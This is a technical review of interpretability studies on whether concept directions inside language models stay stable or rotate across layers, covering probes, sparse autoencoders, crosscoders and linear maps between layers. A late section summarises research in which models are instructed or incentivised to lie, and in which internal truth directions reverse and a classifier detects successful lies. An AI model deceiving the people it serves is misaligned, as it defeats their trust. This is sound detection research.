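The longest stretch of layers with a stable direction appears in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (May 2026). The researchers had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and converted its choices into a preference score for each task. They then trained ridge probes (regularized linear regression) to predict these scores at 20 depths. The cosine similarities between the probes form two blocks, layers 2 to 17 and layers 29 to 59. The later block covers about half of the model's 62 layers, and even probes 30 layers apart within it have a cosine of at least 0.5 and transfer between layers with little loss.

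A cosine of 0.5 may understate how stable this direction is. At layer 32, the researchers refitted the probe five times, leaving out a different one of their five task sources each time. The refitted probes had cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original, so changing the training data at a single layer can rotate the probe's weights by about 45 degrees. Part of the difference between late layers may therefore come from estimation error. These cosines are only a rough guide to the noise floor, since the refits share most of their data and each one changes the mix of tasks.

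The preference vector is stable across about half of the network, although the paper describes it as a single axis that is stable across most of it. Probes at layer 2 already had a correlation of about 0.6 with the model's preferences, compared with a peak of about 0.83, but the early directions were almost perpendicular to the late ones. Accuracy rose smoothly from the early layers to the late ones, so the accuracy curve doesn't show the change in direction.

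The early and late probes may not measure the same thing. When the researchers removed the main preference direction at layer 32 and trained a new probe on what was left, it predicted preferences almost as well as before on familiar topics, but its performance collapsed on topics it had not seen. The activations therefore contain other signals that correlate with preference, such as what a task is about. If the early probes rely on such signals, part of the break between the blocks reflects a change in what the probes detect rather than the rotation of one concept.

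A transformer that solves Sudoku is a simpler case because its concepts have exact definitions. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer model on step-by-step solutions. They fitted 243 probes at each layer, one for every question of the form "is this digit already in this row, column or box?", and tested each probe unchanged at the other layers. Probes from layers 4 to 7 were almost perfect at any layer in that range, while probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at all later layers.

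Kniazev and Fijalkow scored exact matches, which require every one of the model's yes-or-no answers for a group to be correct. This is stricter than AUROC because it also tests each probe's cut-off. The success among layers 4 to 7 is therefore strong evidence that a probe can be reused within that range, although classes this easy to separate could hide some rotation. Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the early probes' failure to the model not having formed this representation before layer 4, so that failure is not evidence of rotation.

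Number directions persist over an even larger share of the depth in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) trained probes to recover numerical values in this model. Probes from one layer worked very well at both near and distant layers, except for the first and last. A probe trained on all layers but one was also nearly 100% accurate at the remaining layer. Numbers may persist unusually well because the token itself largely determines the value, whereas a model has to infer deception or a preference from many tokens.

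### How far stable blocks explain the results

A direction may stay stable over a block of layers, change during a short transition, and then stabilize again, which would reconcile these findings. The table also gives each distance as a share of the network's depth.

| Direction | Distance between layers | Share of depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most risk-taking directions | 8 | 24–29% | cosine near chance |
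| Persona-based risk direction | 14–16 | 44–57% | cosine 0.4–0.5 |
| Preference, early block to late block | 12 or more | 19% or more | nearly perpendicular |
| Preference, within the late block | up to 30 | up to 48% | cosine 0.5 or more |
| Sudoku constraints, layers 4 to 7 | up to 3 | up to 38% | almost perfect transfer |

The preference study fits this account well. The directions at layers 17 and 29 are nearly perpendicular, while those at layers 29 and 59 are similar, even though the second pair is farther apart (30 layers rather than 12). Similarity here depends more on where the layers are than on how far apart they are. The concept's direction is also stable in the second half of the Sudoku model, but the first half doesn't represent the concept in any direction.

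The risk-taking results are partly compatible with blocks as well. In Gemma-3-27B, the late block begins at 42% to 47% of the depth, depending on whether transfer or cosine defines it. The risk-taking study compared layers 8 to 22 in its two 32-layer models. In any pair of these layers that are eight apart, the earlier layer is in the first half of the network and the later one is layer 16 or above. If those models also have a transition just before the middle, almost every such pair has one layer on each side of it. We therefore cannot tell from a near-chance cosine between layers eight apart whether a direction turns steadily or changes once.

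The similarity between directions two layers apart is more informative, and it is evidence against a single transition. The band from layer 8 to layer 22 contains seven neighboring pairs with this spacing. If six pairs had a cosine of 0.8, like neighboring probes in the late preference block, and the seventh had a cosine of 0, the average would be 0.69. The study found about 0.5, so either most risk-taking directions also turn noticeably within the supposed blocks, or their estimates are much noisier.

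Henry's data also suggest that rotation is spread over many layers. The largest single-layer rotation averaged 0.380, not much more than the average rotation per layer of 0.295. If the direction stayed stable for long blocks of layers and changed sharply once, the largest rotation would be many times the average. Each of Henry's regions surrounds a peak in separation. These regions are not stable blocks, because the direction turns more inside them than across their boundaries.

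Even so, a concept's direction at the end of a region keeps some similarity to its direction at the start. The average cosine between the two is 0.285, whereas twelve unrelated turns with a cosine of 0.705 each would leave only about 0.015. Narrow regions account for some of this difference, and noise exaggerates each step. The rest implies that the turns partly undo each other or leave some component of the direction in place. Directions also change less across later region boundaries than across earlier ones. The cosine across the boundary was 0.814 for a concept's first region, then 0.844, 0.863 and 0.905 for the next three, although the last figure comes from only 12 cases.

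There may be another transition near the output. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) argues for one in a study of Greek sentences with different word orders. The study trained a single probe for sentence type on activations pooled from layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each of layers 0 to 19. This directly tests whether early layers share the late format, but a low score could mean either that the formats differ or that the probe learned poorly. Sentence type was easiest to decode in the middle layers, and accuracy fell toward chance in the final ones, so some of the probe's training data contained little of the signal. The number study independently supports treating the ends of a network separately, because the first and last layers were its only exceptions.

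Stable blocks describe preferences in Gemma-3-27B and the second half of the Sudoku model well, but they at best partly describe Henry's concepts and most risk-taking directions, which keep rotating through the middle of the network.

### Concept, model, estimation method and distance

Henry's data are the best evidence on the effect of the model, since the concepts, texts and estimation method were the same for all 29 models. The models' averages ranged from 0.103 to 0.489 and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, they were 0.403, 0.441, 0.489, 0.351 and 0.326. Some of these differences may come from where the regions happened to fall. The number of layers has a clearer effect on the speed of rotation. GPT-2, with 12 layers, rotated by an average of 0.586 per layer, while Gemma-2-9b, with 42, averaged 0.118. A shallow model has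 to make the same changes in fewer layers, so a gap of eight layers can involve much more rotation in one model than in another.

However, distance alone does not explain the disagreement, because most risk-taking directions lost their similarity over about a quarter of the depth, while the preference direction kept much of its similarity over almost half.

How much a direction rotates depends somewhat on the concept. In Henry's study, formality and credibility rotated least, and concepts that rotated more tended to have main regions that ended deeper in the model. The rank correlation between a concept's average cosine and the depth where its main region ended was −0.75. After controlling for the width of the regions, the correlation was −0.54 in the 23 models that Henry used for the depth figures. Across all 29 models, it was −0.44 and no longer statistically significant. None of the 17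 concepts was close to stable. The study did not include preferences, numbers or Sudoku constraints, so those concepts could still be more stable.

The estimation method is at least as plausible an explanation. The persona direction differed from the other risk-taking directions even though the four models and the general topic were the same. The persistent preference direction came from ridge probes trained on 4,000 tasks, whereas Henry and most of the risk-taking methods used mean differences from far fewer examples. Computing mean differences between preferred and rejected tasks in Gemma-3-27B, and training ridge probes on Henry's concepts, would test this directly. If the late preference block still appeared with mean differences, the explanation would have to be the concept or the model.

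### Why two concepts need the same layer

Rotation can also distort comparisons between concepts when their directions come from different layers. Suppose two concepts have identical directions at every layer, $(1, 0)$ at layer 10 and $(0, 1)$ at layer 20. Comparing the first concept at layer 10 with the second at layer 20 gives a cosine of 0, so they appear unrelated. Comparing them at the same layer gives the correct value of 1.

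Researchers can run into this problem when they pick the best layer for each direction separately. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually influenced its answer. In one comparison, each vector came from the layer selected for its own dataset. Several vectors had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other, but the one for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions, aligned with none of them. That vector came from layer 3, and it still changed the model's behavior on MMLU, a different set of questions. Its low cosines may be due more to the choice of layer than to the dataset. The paper avoided this ambiguity for another set of vectors by rebuilding them all at the same layer, near the middle of the network.

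The measured similarity between two directions across several layers can depend on whether the cosines or the directions are averaged. The risk-taking study computed the absolute cosine between two directions at each layer and then averaged the cosines. On the same data, averaging each direction over the layers first and then computing one cosine gave a result that differed by a factor of about eight. The paper attributes this difference to averaging nearly perpendicular vectors. That cannot be the whole reason, because both procedures would give the same answer if the two directions had the same cosine at every layer and were perpendicular across layers. Changes of sign could explain the rest. If the cosine is 0.4 at one layer and −0.4 at another, the average absolute cosine is 0.4, but the averaged vectors have a cosine of 0. Anyone who averages absolute cosines should therefore check the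 signs too.

Comparing directions at the same layer can still give different results depending on the layer. In the risk-taking study, directions from related methods grew more alike between about 25% and 50% of the depth, and then their similarity leveled off. A researcher who looked only at 25% would have found the methods' directions much less alike than one who looked at the middle. Directions that changed the model's behavior stayed nearly perpendicular throughout to those that changed its description of itself, so any layer in the range would have led to the same conclusion about them.

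## Features learned from many layers at once

In the studies discussed so far, researchers chose each concept in advance and labelled examples of it. Other methods find recurring patterns in the activations from unlabelled text, and researchers then work out what each pattern means. These methods can follow thousands of features across layers at once, but without labels to identify the same concept at each layer, they need a rule for deciding when features at two layers are the same. That rule partly determines how much drift a study can find.

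### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that describes an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. Its encoder turns the vector $h$ into a list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

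ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while limiting how many features are active at once. Each feature's concept direction is its decoder vector, one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A feature fires on a token when its activation is above zero, and researchers name it by looking at the texts where it fires most strongly.

Researchers normally train a separate SAE at each layer, so the features of neighboring layers are not matched to each other. Matching them afterward is difficult because even two dictionaries for the same layer can differ a great deal. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, the SAEs had only 30% of their features in common.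 Because so many features go unmatched even within one layer, a feature without a match at the next layer is weak evidence that the model represents something different there.

### Two definitions of the same feature

By one definition, a feature is the same at two layers if it has the same direction at both. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted a single dictionary to all 12 layers of the language model BERT, so each feature was one fixed direction whose strength they could plot against depth. The curves were fairly smooth, and features that were strong in early layers faded gradually. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to separately trained SAEs by matching each feature to the one at another layer whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to its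 own.

The second definition treats a feature as the same at two layers if it fires on the same inputs, whatever its direction. In the earlier two-entry example, an update of $(-c, c)$ moves a concept from the first entry to the second. This is a change from one feature to another under the first definition, but a 90-degree rotation of a single feature under the second. A study that uses the first definition therefore cannot find a large rotation, since it counts any large rotation as a change of feature. The second definition can instead merge different features that happen to occur together, such as an early one for the name of a US state and a later one for the expectation that a comma follows.

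Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used the second definition to compare adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. They considered decoder cosines but dropped them after unpromising early results, noting that the stream's organization might change with depth. They counted a feature as passed on if its activations over 10 million tokens had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some feature in the next layer. A feature for panic passed this test at six layers in a row. Other features combined earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 features did, one for Baltic places and one mainly for Estonian names. Some features became more specialized. One at layer 2 fired on the word "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific texts, and a related feature at layer 4 fired only on evidence in court.

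More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in later layers the share rose to 80%. The strict threshold and the random differences between dictionaries both inflate these figures. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing features survived in the part of the next layer's activation that its SAE had failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. However, they looked along each feature's old direction, so they could have missed features that had rotated.

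Interventions also show that cosine matching misses links between layers. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied one MLP in Pythia-160M, looking for cases where a feature in the residual stream before the MLP and a feature in the MLP's output together predicted a feature in the stream afterwards. They then removed the MLP feature and counted the link as strong if the resulting feature changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong links, neither contributing feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the resulting feature. With a threshold of 0.4, cosine matching would still have missed 62.1%. In a partial test on Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 53.6% and 18.9%.

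In Pythia, 70.2% of the candidate links where the MLP feature and the result had a cosine of at least 0.7 were strong, so a high cosine was informative when it occurred. Many of the missed links may be cases where the MLP builds a new feature out of old ones, so the 88.0% does not measure how often features rotate.

### How a crosscoder works

In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that builds the second definition into training. The crosscoder of Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, is an SAE that covers many layers with one shared set of features. Each layer has its own encoder weights, and the crosscoder adds up their outputs to get a single list of feature activations for each token:

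$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big).$$

Each layer also has its own decoder, which must rebuild that layer's activation from the shared list:

$$\hat h_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}.$$

A feature therefore has one activation per token but a separate decoder vector at every layer. If $d_{\ell,i}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, training minimizes

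$$\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert^2 + \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_{\ell,i} \rVert .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the total length of each active feature's decoder vectors. Neither term depends on the angle between a feature's decoder vectors at different layers, so any similarity between those vectors comes from the model's activations.

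These decoder vectors are closely related to the mean-difference direction. In a crosscoder with no sparsity penalty and a single feature that is either on (1) or off (0), the error is smallest when the offset $b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$ equals the average activation of the tokens where the feature is off, and the offset plus the decoder vector equals the average of the tokens where it is on. The decoder vector is then exactly the difference between the two averages. In a real crosscoder, it is roughly the part of this difference that other active features do not account for. Drift between decoder vectors is thus similar to drift between mean differences, except that the positive examples are the tokens where the learned feature is on.

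### Drift in Anthropic's crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, after rescaling the activations so that each layer counted about equally. For the same total number of features, it reached a much lower loss than separate SAEs, which indicates that the layers share a lot of structure. Most features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. Some faded suddenly, but many had sizable decoder vectors at most or all layers.

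The directions of most features were far more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature stayed strong. One feature kept a fairly stable direction for as long as it was strong, another drifted at about the rate that it faded, and a third lasted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. These results suggest that drift is not limited to concepts chosen by researchers. Lindsey and colleagues present them as preliminary, and the evidence is mostly plots of individual features, including 36 picked at random. Chance is also an easy baseline to beat, and estimating a noise floor would require training a second crosscoder from different starting weights.

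Another experiment studied a single MLP. The encoder took only the residual stream before the MLP as input, and the decoders reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Some features had long decoder vectors only for the stream, some only for the output, and some for both. In the last group, each feature's two decoder vectors had a low positive correlation on average, but the correlation varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that MLPs seem to relay many features without transforming them, but write them along a different axis, and that this may explain why directions drift.

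The size of the turn depends on how much the MLP writes. In the earlier two-entry example, adding a second copy of the concept at full strength turned the direction by 45 degrees. A copy half as strong would turn it by about 27 degrees.

### Features with one fixed direction

The multi-layer SAE in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) uses the first definition. It is an ordinary SAE that treats the activations from different layers as separate training examples. Each feature has the same direction at every layer, but its activation can differ between layers, which a crosscoder does not allow. Lawson and colleagues started with a crosscoder-like design but abandoned it because a single activation per token cannot show at which layers a feature is active.

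They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on afterwards, since the residual stream carries information forward. To test this, they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across layers. In Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the spread was wide over 10 million tokens, with the variance in layer number within a feature averaging 54% to 88% of the total variance. But for any one token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's own variance over all tokens. A typical feature might fire at layer 4 for one token and layer 12 for another, but rarely at both for the same token.

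A feature with a fixed direction could switch off so soon because the concept's direction rotates away from it. But if each concept rotated the same way for every token, the feature would always be active at about the same depth, so the variation between tokens needs another explanation. The model may work out the same information earlier in some contexts than in others. The SAE may also drop a feature that is still present, because it keeps only the 32 strongest features in each vector.

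Lawson and colleagues also tested whether a common change of coordinates could explain the result. Before training, they translated the activations with the tuned lens, a learned linear map from each layer's activations into the format of the last layer. This should have let features stay active across more layers, but the results were broadly the same. The spread within a feature over many tokens fell to between 37% and 41% of the total. The spread for a single token rose as a share of this within-feature spread, but part of that rise could come from dividing by a smaller number.

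### Which layers a crosscoder feature depends on

A long decoder vector at every layer does not mean that a feature takes information from every layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, separated the two by measuring each feature's coherence in two ways. Norm coherence uses the lengths of the decoder vectors. Functional coherence uses the encoder's inputs. The researchers set the input from one layer to zero, leave the others unchanged, and record the average relative change $S_\ell$ in the feature's activation. After doing this for every layer, they compute

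$$\text{functional coherence} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}.$$

With eight layers, the coherence is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. If removing one layer lowers the activation by 90% and removing any one of the other seven lowers it by 10%, the coherence is $(0.9 + 0.7)/0.9 \approx 1.8$. Norm coherence uses the same formula, with lengths in place of the changes in activation.

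Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models with up to about 2 billion parameters. Norm coherence was above 7 on average, as earlier work would suggest, but functional coherence was only about 2. They attribute the low functional coherence to the standard crosscoder's design, in which the weights for different layers are independent and the loss does not penalize a feature for depending on a single layer.

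Their remedy, the fmxcoder, builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components, so a change at one layer also affects the others. During training, it also masks each layer's input at random, typically with a probability of 5%, but must still reconstruct every layer. A feature that depends on one layer therefore fails whenever that layer is masked. In Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed at about 2 out of 8 with the shared components alone. Adding masking roughly doubled it, but even with a masking probability of 10%, it reached only about 4.

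The fmxcoder features with high functional coherence had recognizable meanings, such as verbs of advocacy (7.1) or US states and cities (6.9). The lowest-scoring features responded to surface patterns such as digits. In Gemma 2 2B, an automated judge classed 3,319 of the fmxcoder's 16,384 features as meaningful concepts, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder.

But higher coherence did not make individual features better classifiers. On six classification tasks in Pythia-410M, the best single feature had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 47.4 for the standard crosscoder and 65.0 for an SAE. Shared components raised the crosscoder's score to 74.3 without improving functional coherence. Adding the masking that did improve coherence lowered the score to 68.1.

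This means that some of the apparent drift in Anthropic's finding may not be the rotation of a single concept. Suppose a feature's activation depends almost entirely on layer 5. Its decoder vector at layer 12 then shows how layer 12 differs between tokens that the crosscoder separated using layer 5. That difference might be the same concept along a new direction, something the model derived from the concept, or something that tends to occur with it. The MLP experiment has the same ambiguity because its encoder received only the stream before the MLP, although a model can derive less in one MLP than across many layers.

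A concept may be present in all the layers even when functional coherence is low. If all eight layers contain the same information, the encoder can use one and ignore the rest without losing information. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a token is a digit at any depth. Demou and colleagues measured which layers the encoder depends on, not the angles between decoder vectors, and their standard crosscoders differed from Anthropic's in the layers they covered and in how they enforced sparsity. Their result weakens the claim that a crosscoder feature is one concept spanning many layers, but it doesn't show how much concepts rotate. It also doesn't affect the evidence for rotation from labelled concepts, because those labels come from the texts.

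### Fragmentation in the model or in the method

When a concept appears as several poorly aligned features at different layers, the model may represent it that way, or the training method may have split it. Separately trained SAEs can split a concept through random variation alone. A multi-layer SAE gives each feature the same direction at every layer, so it has to split any concept whose direction changes enough between layers.

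A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can also create false boundaries, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* when they compared a base model with its chat version. The penalty on decoder length sometimes shrank a feature's vector for the base model to zero even though the concept was present there. In other cases, the crosscoder split a shared concept into separate features for the two models. Both errors made concepts the base model already had look like products of chat training. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features per batch, largely solved the problem. A similar error between layers would make one continuous concept look like two, with the first ending at one layer and the second starting at the next, but Minder and colleagues did not test that. Demou and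 colleagues already used BatchTopK, so the dependence on one or two layers must have a different cause.

One way to tell rotation from replacement is to predict the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map with an offset between selected layers and found that it explained much of the variation in the later activations. They then trained each later SAE only on what the map could not predict, which gave dictionaries with less duplication. The same kind of map can test for drift. If $A$ is the matrix of the map and the model represents the same feature in a new direction, $A d_\ell$ should point roughly the same way as $d_m$, even when $d_\ell$ and $d_m$ have a low cosine. Agreement would not prove that the meaning is unchanged, because the map also captures correlations between different concepts.

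For a stronger test, a researcher who suspects that a feature represents US states can label new texts by whether they mention one, without consulting the crosscoder. They can then compute mean differences at every layer from independent halves of the data. If the corrected cosines between layers are low but a new probe works at each layer, the model itself represents the concept along different directions. If the mean differences stay aligned where the learned features do not, the training method produced the split.

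## Why directions change with depth

Why a direction changed determines whether a researcher can repair a probe that stops working at a later layer. If the model still encodes the same information along another axis, the researcher can translate the old direction into the new one, but translation will not help if the model now represents a different concept.

Four things could cause the rotation that remains after correcting for noise. The whole coordinate system may shift between layers, which would turn every direction together. A layer may copy one feature to a new axis, as MLPs seem to do when they relay features. The model may compute a different, more refined concept that has the same label in the researcher's examples. Or it may transform the concept to produce the answer the prompt requires. Several of these can happen between the same two layers. The table lists the evidence that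 would favor each explanation, including the result of fitting a linear map between the two layers on ordinary text.

| Explanation | Does the linear map carry the direction across? | Observation that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinate system shifts | Yes | Unrelated concepts turn too, and the angles between them stay the same |
| A layer copies the feature to a new axis | Yes | Unrelated concepts stay where they were |
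| A refined concept shares the old label | Only in part | Old and new probes disagree on examples where the two concepts differ |
| The model transforms the concept for its answer | Not for every instruction | The same statements give different late directions under different instructions |

### The tuned lens and shifting coordinates

The idea of shifting coordinates comes partly from attempts to read a model's next-token prediction before the last layer. The logit lens, introduced by nostalgebraist in 2020, applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate activation. It works reasonably well for GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that it fails in several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had read last.

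Belrose and colleagues attributed part of the problem to "representational drift", meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently. As evidence, they compared the layers of Pythia 12B by their covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the activations vary together. Once they had removed two extreme entries, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned linear map and an offset for each layer:

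$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

They trained each $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the resulting token probabilities match the model's final ones. The predictions were far better than the logit lens's throughout the network. A map trained for one layer also worked at nearby layers with little loss, and the loss tended to be larger where the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 between loss and similarity). *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the tuned lens with several methods that use the same kind of correction.

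*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) treats the need for these maps as a sign that the stream's coordinates change with depth. However, a map trained to match the final output can also learn to approximate what the later layers compute, such as turning a feature for France into a prediction of "Paris". Changes in covariance are also ambiguous, because new features change the covariance even if every old feature keeps its direction.

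Turning all directions in the residual stream together by a large angle would also require large updates. The symmetry that Elhage and colleagues described only allows the same rotation at every layer. Turning a vector by an angle $\theta$ without changing its length requires an update $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times as long as the vector. If every direction turned by 45 degrees per layer, roughly the average for the concept directions in Henry's data, each layer's update would have to be about three-quarters as long as the stream itself. Turning only one concept's small component takes a much smaller update.

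Some common rotation probably happens, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rotation in concept directions. Lawson and colleagues found that activations at neighboring layers remain relatively similar even after subtracting their average, and that they are more similar in larger models. The tuned lens also made little difference to the results of their multi-layer autoencoder. The evidence for some common rotation comes from an analysis by Fernando and Guitchounts, cited in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, of how small changes to a layer's input affect its output. They found that rotation dominates in early layers, while late layers come closer to stretching the stream along fixed axes.

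### Carrying a direction forward with a linear map

To test whether a direction has only changed axes, a researcher can record activations at layers $\ell$ and $m$ on ordinary text, such as web pages that nobody chose for the concept. They then fit the linear map that best predicts the later activation from the earlier one at the same token:

$$h_m = A h_\ell + b + e,$$

where $e$ is whatever the map fails to predict. Applying this equation to the labelled examples and subtracting the average of the negative ones from the average of the positive ones gives

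$$d_m = A d_\ell + (\bar e^{+} - \bar e^{-}).$$

The first term is the part of the later direction that the general map accounts for, and the second is the remainder. As with learned features, a high cosine between $A d_\ell$ and $d_m$ suggests a change of axis.

If the map were fitted on the labelled examples, a match would be uninformative, because with a few hundred examples and millions of entries in $A$, the map could match the two directions whatever the model did. The text used for fitting must also vary enough along the concept direction, since a map fitted only on recipes may be useless for deception. Directions from shuffled labels provide a baseline for how well the map carries an arbitrary difference.

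A linear map between two layers can fit well whether the coordinate system shifted or a layer copied one feature to a new direction, because both operations are linear. Suppose the stream has three entries, with the concept in the first, an unrelated feature in the second and nothing in the third. A layer that moves only the concept to the third entry turns $(x, y, 0)$ into $(0, y, x)$. A rotation of the whole space might give $(0, x, y)$ instead, which moves both. Measuring a dozen unrelated concepts at both layers would therefore separate the two explanations. A pure rotation also preserves the cosine between any two concept directions, which a researcher can check without fitting a map.

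Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted such maps for many pairs of layers in one model. They used features that a sparse autoencoder had learned at the later layer, rather than labelled concepts. For each feature, they compared the true activation along its decoder vector with the one the map predicted. For layer 10, maps from one or four layers earlier explained more than 95% of the variance for many features. Fewer features reached that level over longer distances, and prediction was generally worse in the later layers even over short ones. The one exception, which is unexplained, was layer 21, where the maps did worst from ten layers earlier and improved over longer distances.

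They also replaced the model's activations with the map's predictions at 5 of 256 token positions. Across fewer than five layers, this harmed next-token prediction less than 1.2% as much as setting the same activations to zero. Across ten layers, it did 7.1% as much harm. Over short distances, a linear map therefore preserves most of what the model uses to predict the next token, at least when only a few positions are replaced.

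Szablewski and Masiak take a poor prediction as a sign that later layers computed the feature anew. But attention could also have brought the feature in from another token, since their maps use only the same token's earlier activation. A good prediction doesn't prove that a feature only changed axis, because the maps also predict features that the model builds as a weighted sum of several earlier ones. Their results make a change of axis plausible for many features over a few layers, but less plausible over ten or more.

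### A refined concept under the old label

A label such as "formal" can fit several properties at once. An early layer might respond to vocabulary, and a later one to the tone of the whole message. If every formal example in the data uses long words and every informal one uses slang, probes at both layers reach the same accuracy, and the change in direction looks like the rotation of one concept. (Some truth probes have a similar problem, because early layers can respond to whether a statement is affirmative or negated.)

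To detect this, a researcher needs examples where the two properties disagree, such as a formal letter that quotes slang and a casual message full of long words. If the early probe's scores follow the vocabulary and the late probe's scores follow the tone, the probes are detecting different concepts. The researcher can also check using only the original data, by correlating the two layers' scores within each class. After a copy or a shift of coordinates, an example that scored unusually high among the positive examples at the early layer should still do so at the late one. A high correlation across all the examples is not enough, since any two probes that separate the classes well produce one.

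### Truth directions under instructions to lie

In *Representations in Motion* (October 2026), Yang, Chan and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the requested answer affects a direction. They tested three chat models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on true and false statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. For each instruction, they computed the mean difference in activations between true and false statements at a single token position. They then measured the cosine between the two resulting directions at each layer.

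This angle is between two prompt conditions at the same layer, whereas Henry and most of the other studies so far measured angles between layers. The angle between the conditions could stay at zero even if the truth direction rotated a lot from layer to layer under both instructions.

In the early layers where true and false statements first separate, the honest and lying directions are almost parallel. Their cosine similarity begins to drop around layer 9 of 32, and they become perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite in the later ones. Yang and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction.

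They repeated the experiment with 156 differently worded instructions to lie. In the sycophancy task, the user stated a wrong opinion and the system prompt instructed the model to agree. In a spatial task unrelated to truth, Alice and Bob sit facing each other, a plant stands on Alice's left, and the model has to say whether the plant is on the left or the right from Alice's or Bob's point of view. As a control, they compared questions the model reliably answered correctly with ones it reliably got wrong. They had not instructed the model to answer incorrectly, so they expected no transformation.

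The measure for each prompt was the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The main analysis included only the trials where the model did what the prompt asked. The fourth column of the table shows where the cosine would end if it started at 1.

| Task | Prompts | Average drop | Cosine after the drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | −0.45 | below 0.0001 |
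| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.40 | −0.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.16 | −0.16 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination control | 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |

The average for lying corresponds to an angle of about 117 degrees, so the reversal is usually incomplete. The p-values come from shuffling the true and false labels (or left and right) 10,000 times and recomputing the drop each time. For sycophancy, 63% of the shuffles gave a drop at least as large as the real one, while the control, which was supposed to show no rotation, showed a statistically significant drop. Yang and colleagues argue that the cosine means less in the control because true and false statements separate poorly there and form curved patterns. Their argument is reasonable, but the evidence for lying and spatial perspective is still much stronger than the evidence for sycophancy.

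They also followed individual trials through the layers, using a few directions for truth, for the instruction and for whether a lie succeeded. A classifier given these paths distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and with 77% accuracy on instructions it had not seen. The paths began to separate around layer 9, as the average directions did. The truth directions also rotated apart in role-play prompts that gave the model a reason to deceive, such as a sales target, without telling it to lie.

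### Rotation or a change in the mixture

The late reversal does not require any feature to rotate. Suppose that the activation contains a fixed truth direction $t$ and a separate fixed direction $r$ for the reply the model is about to give, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. Under honest instructions, true statements get the reply "True", while under lying instructions they get "False". If the two features have strengths $p$ and $q$, the measured directions are

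$$d_{\text{honest}} = p\,t + q\,r, \qquad d_{\text{lying}} = p\,t - q\,r,$$

and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{p^2 - q^2}{p^2 + q^2}.$$

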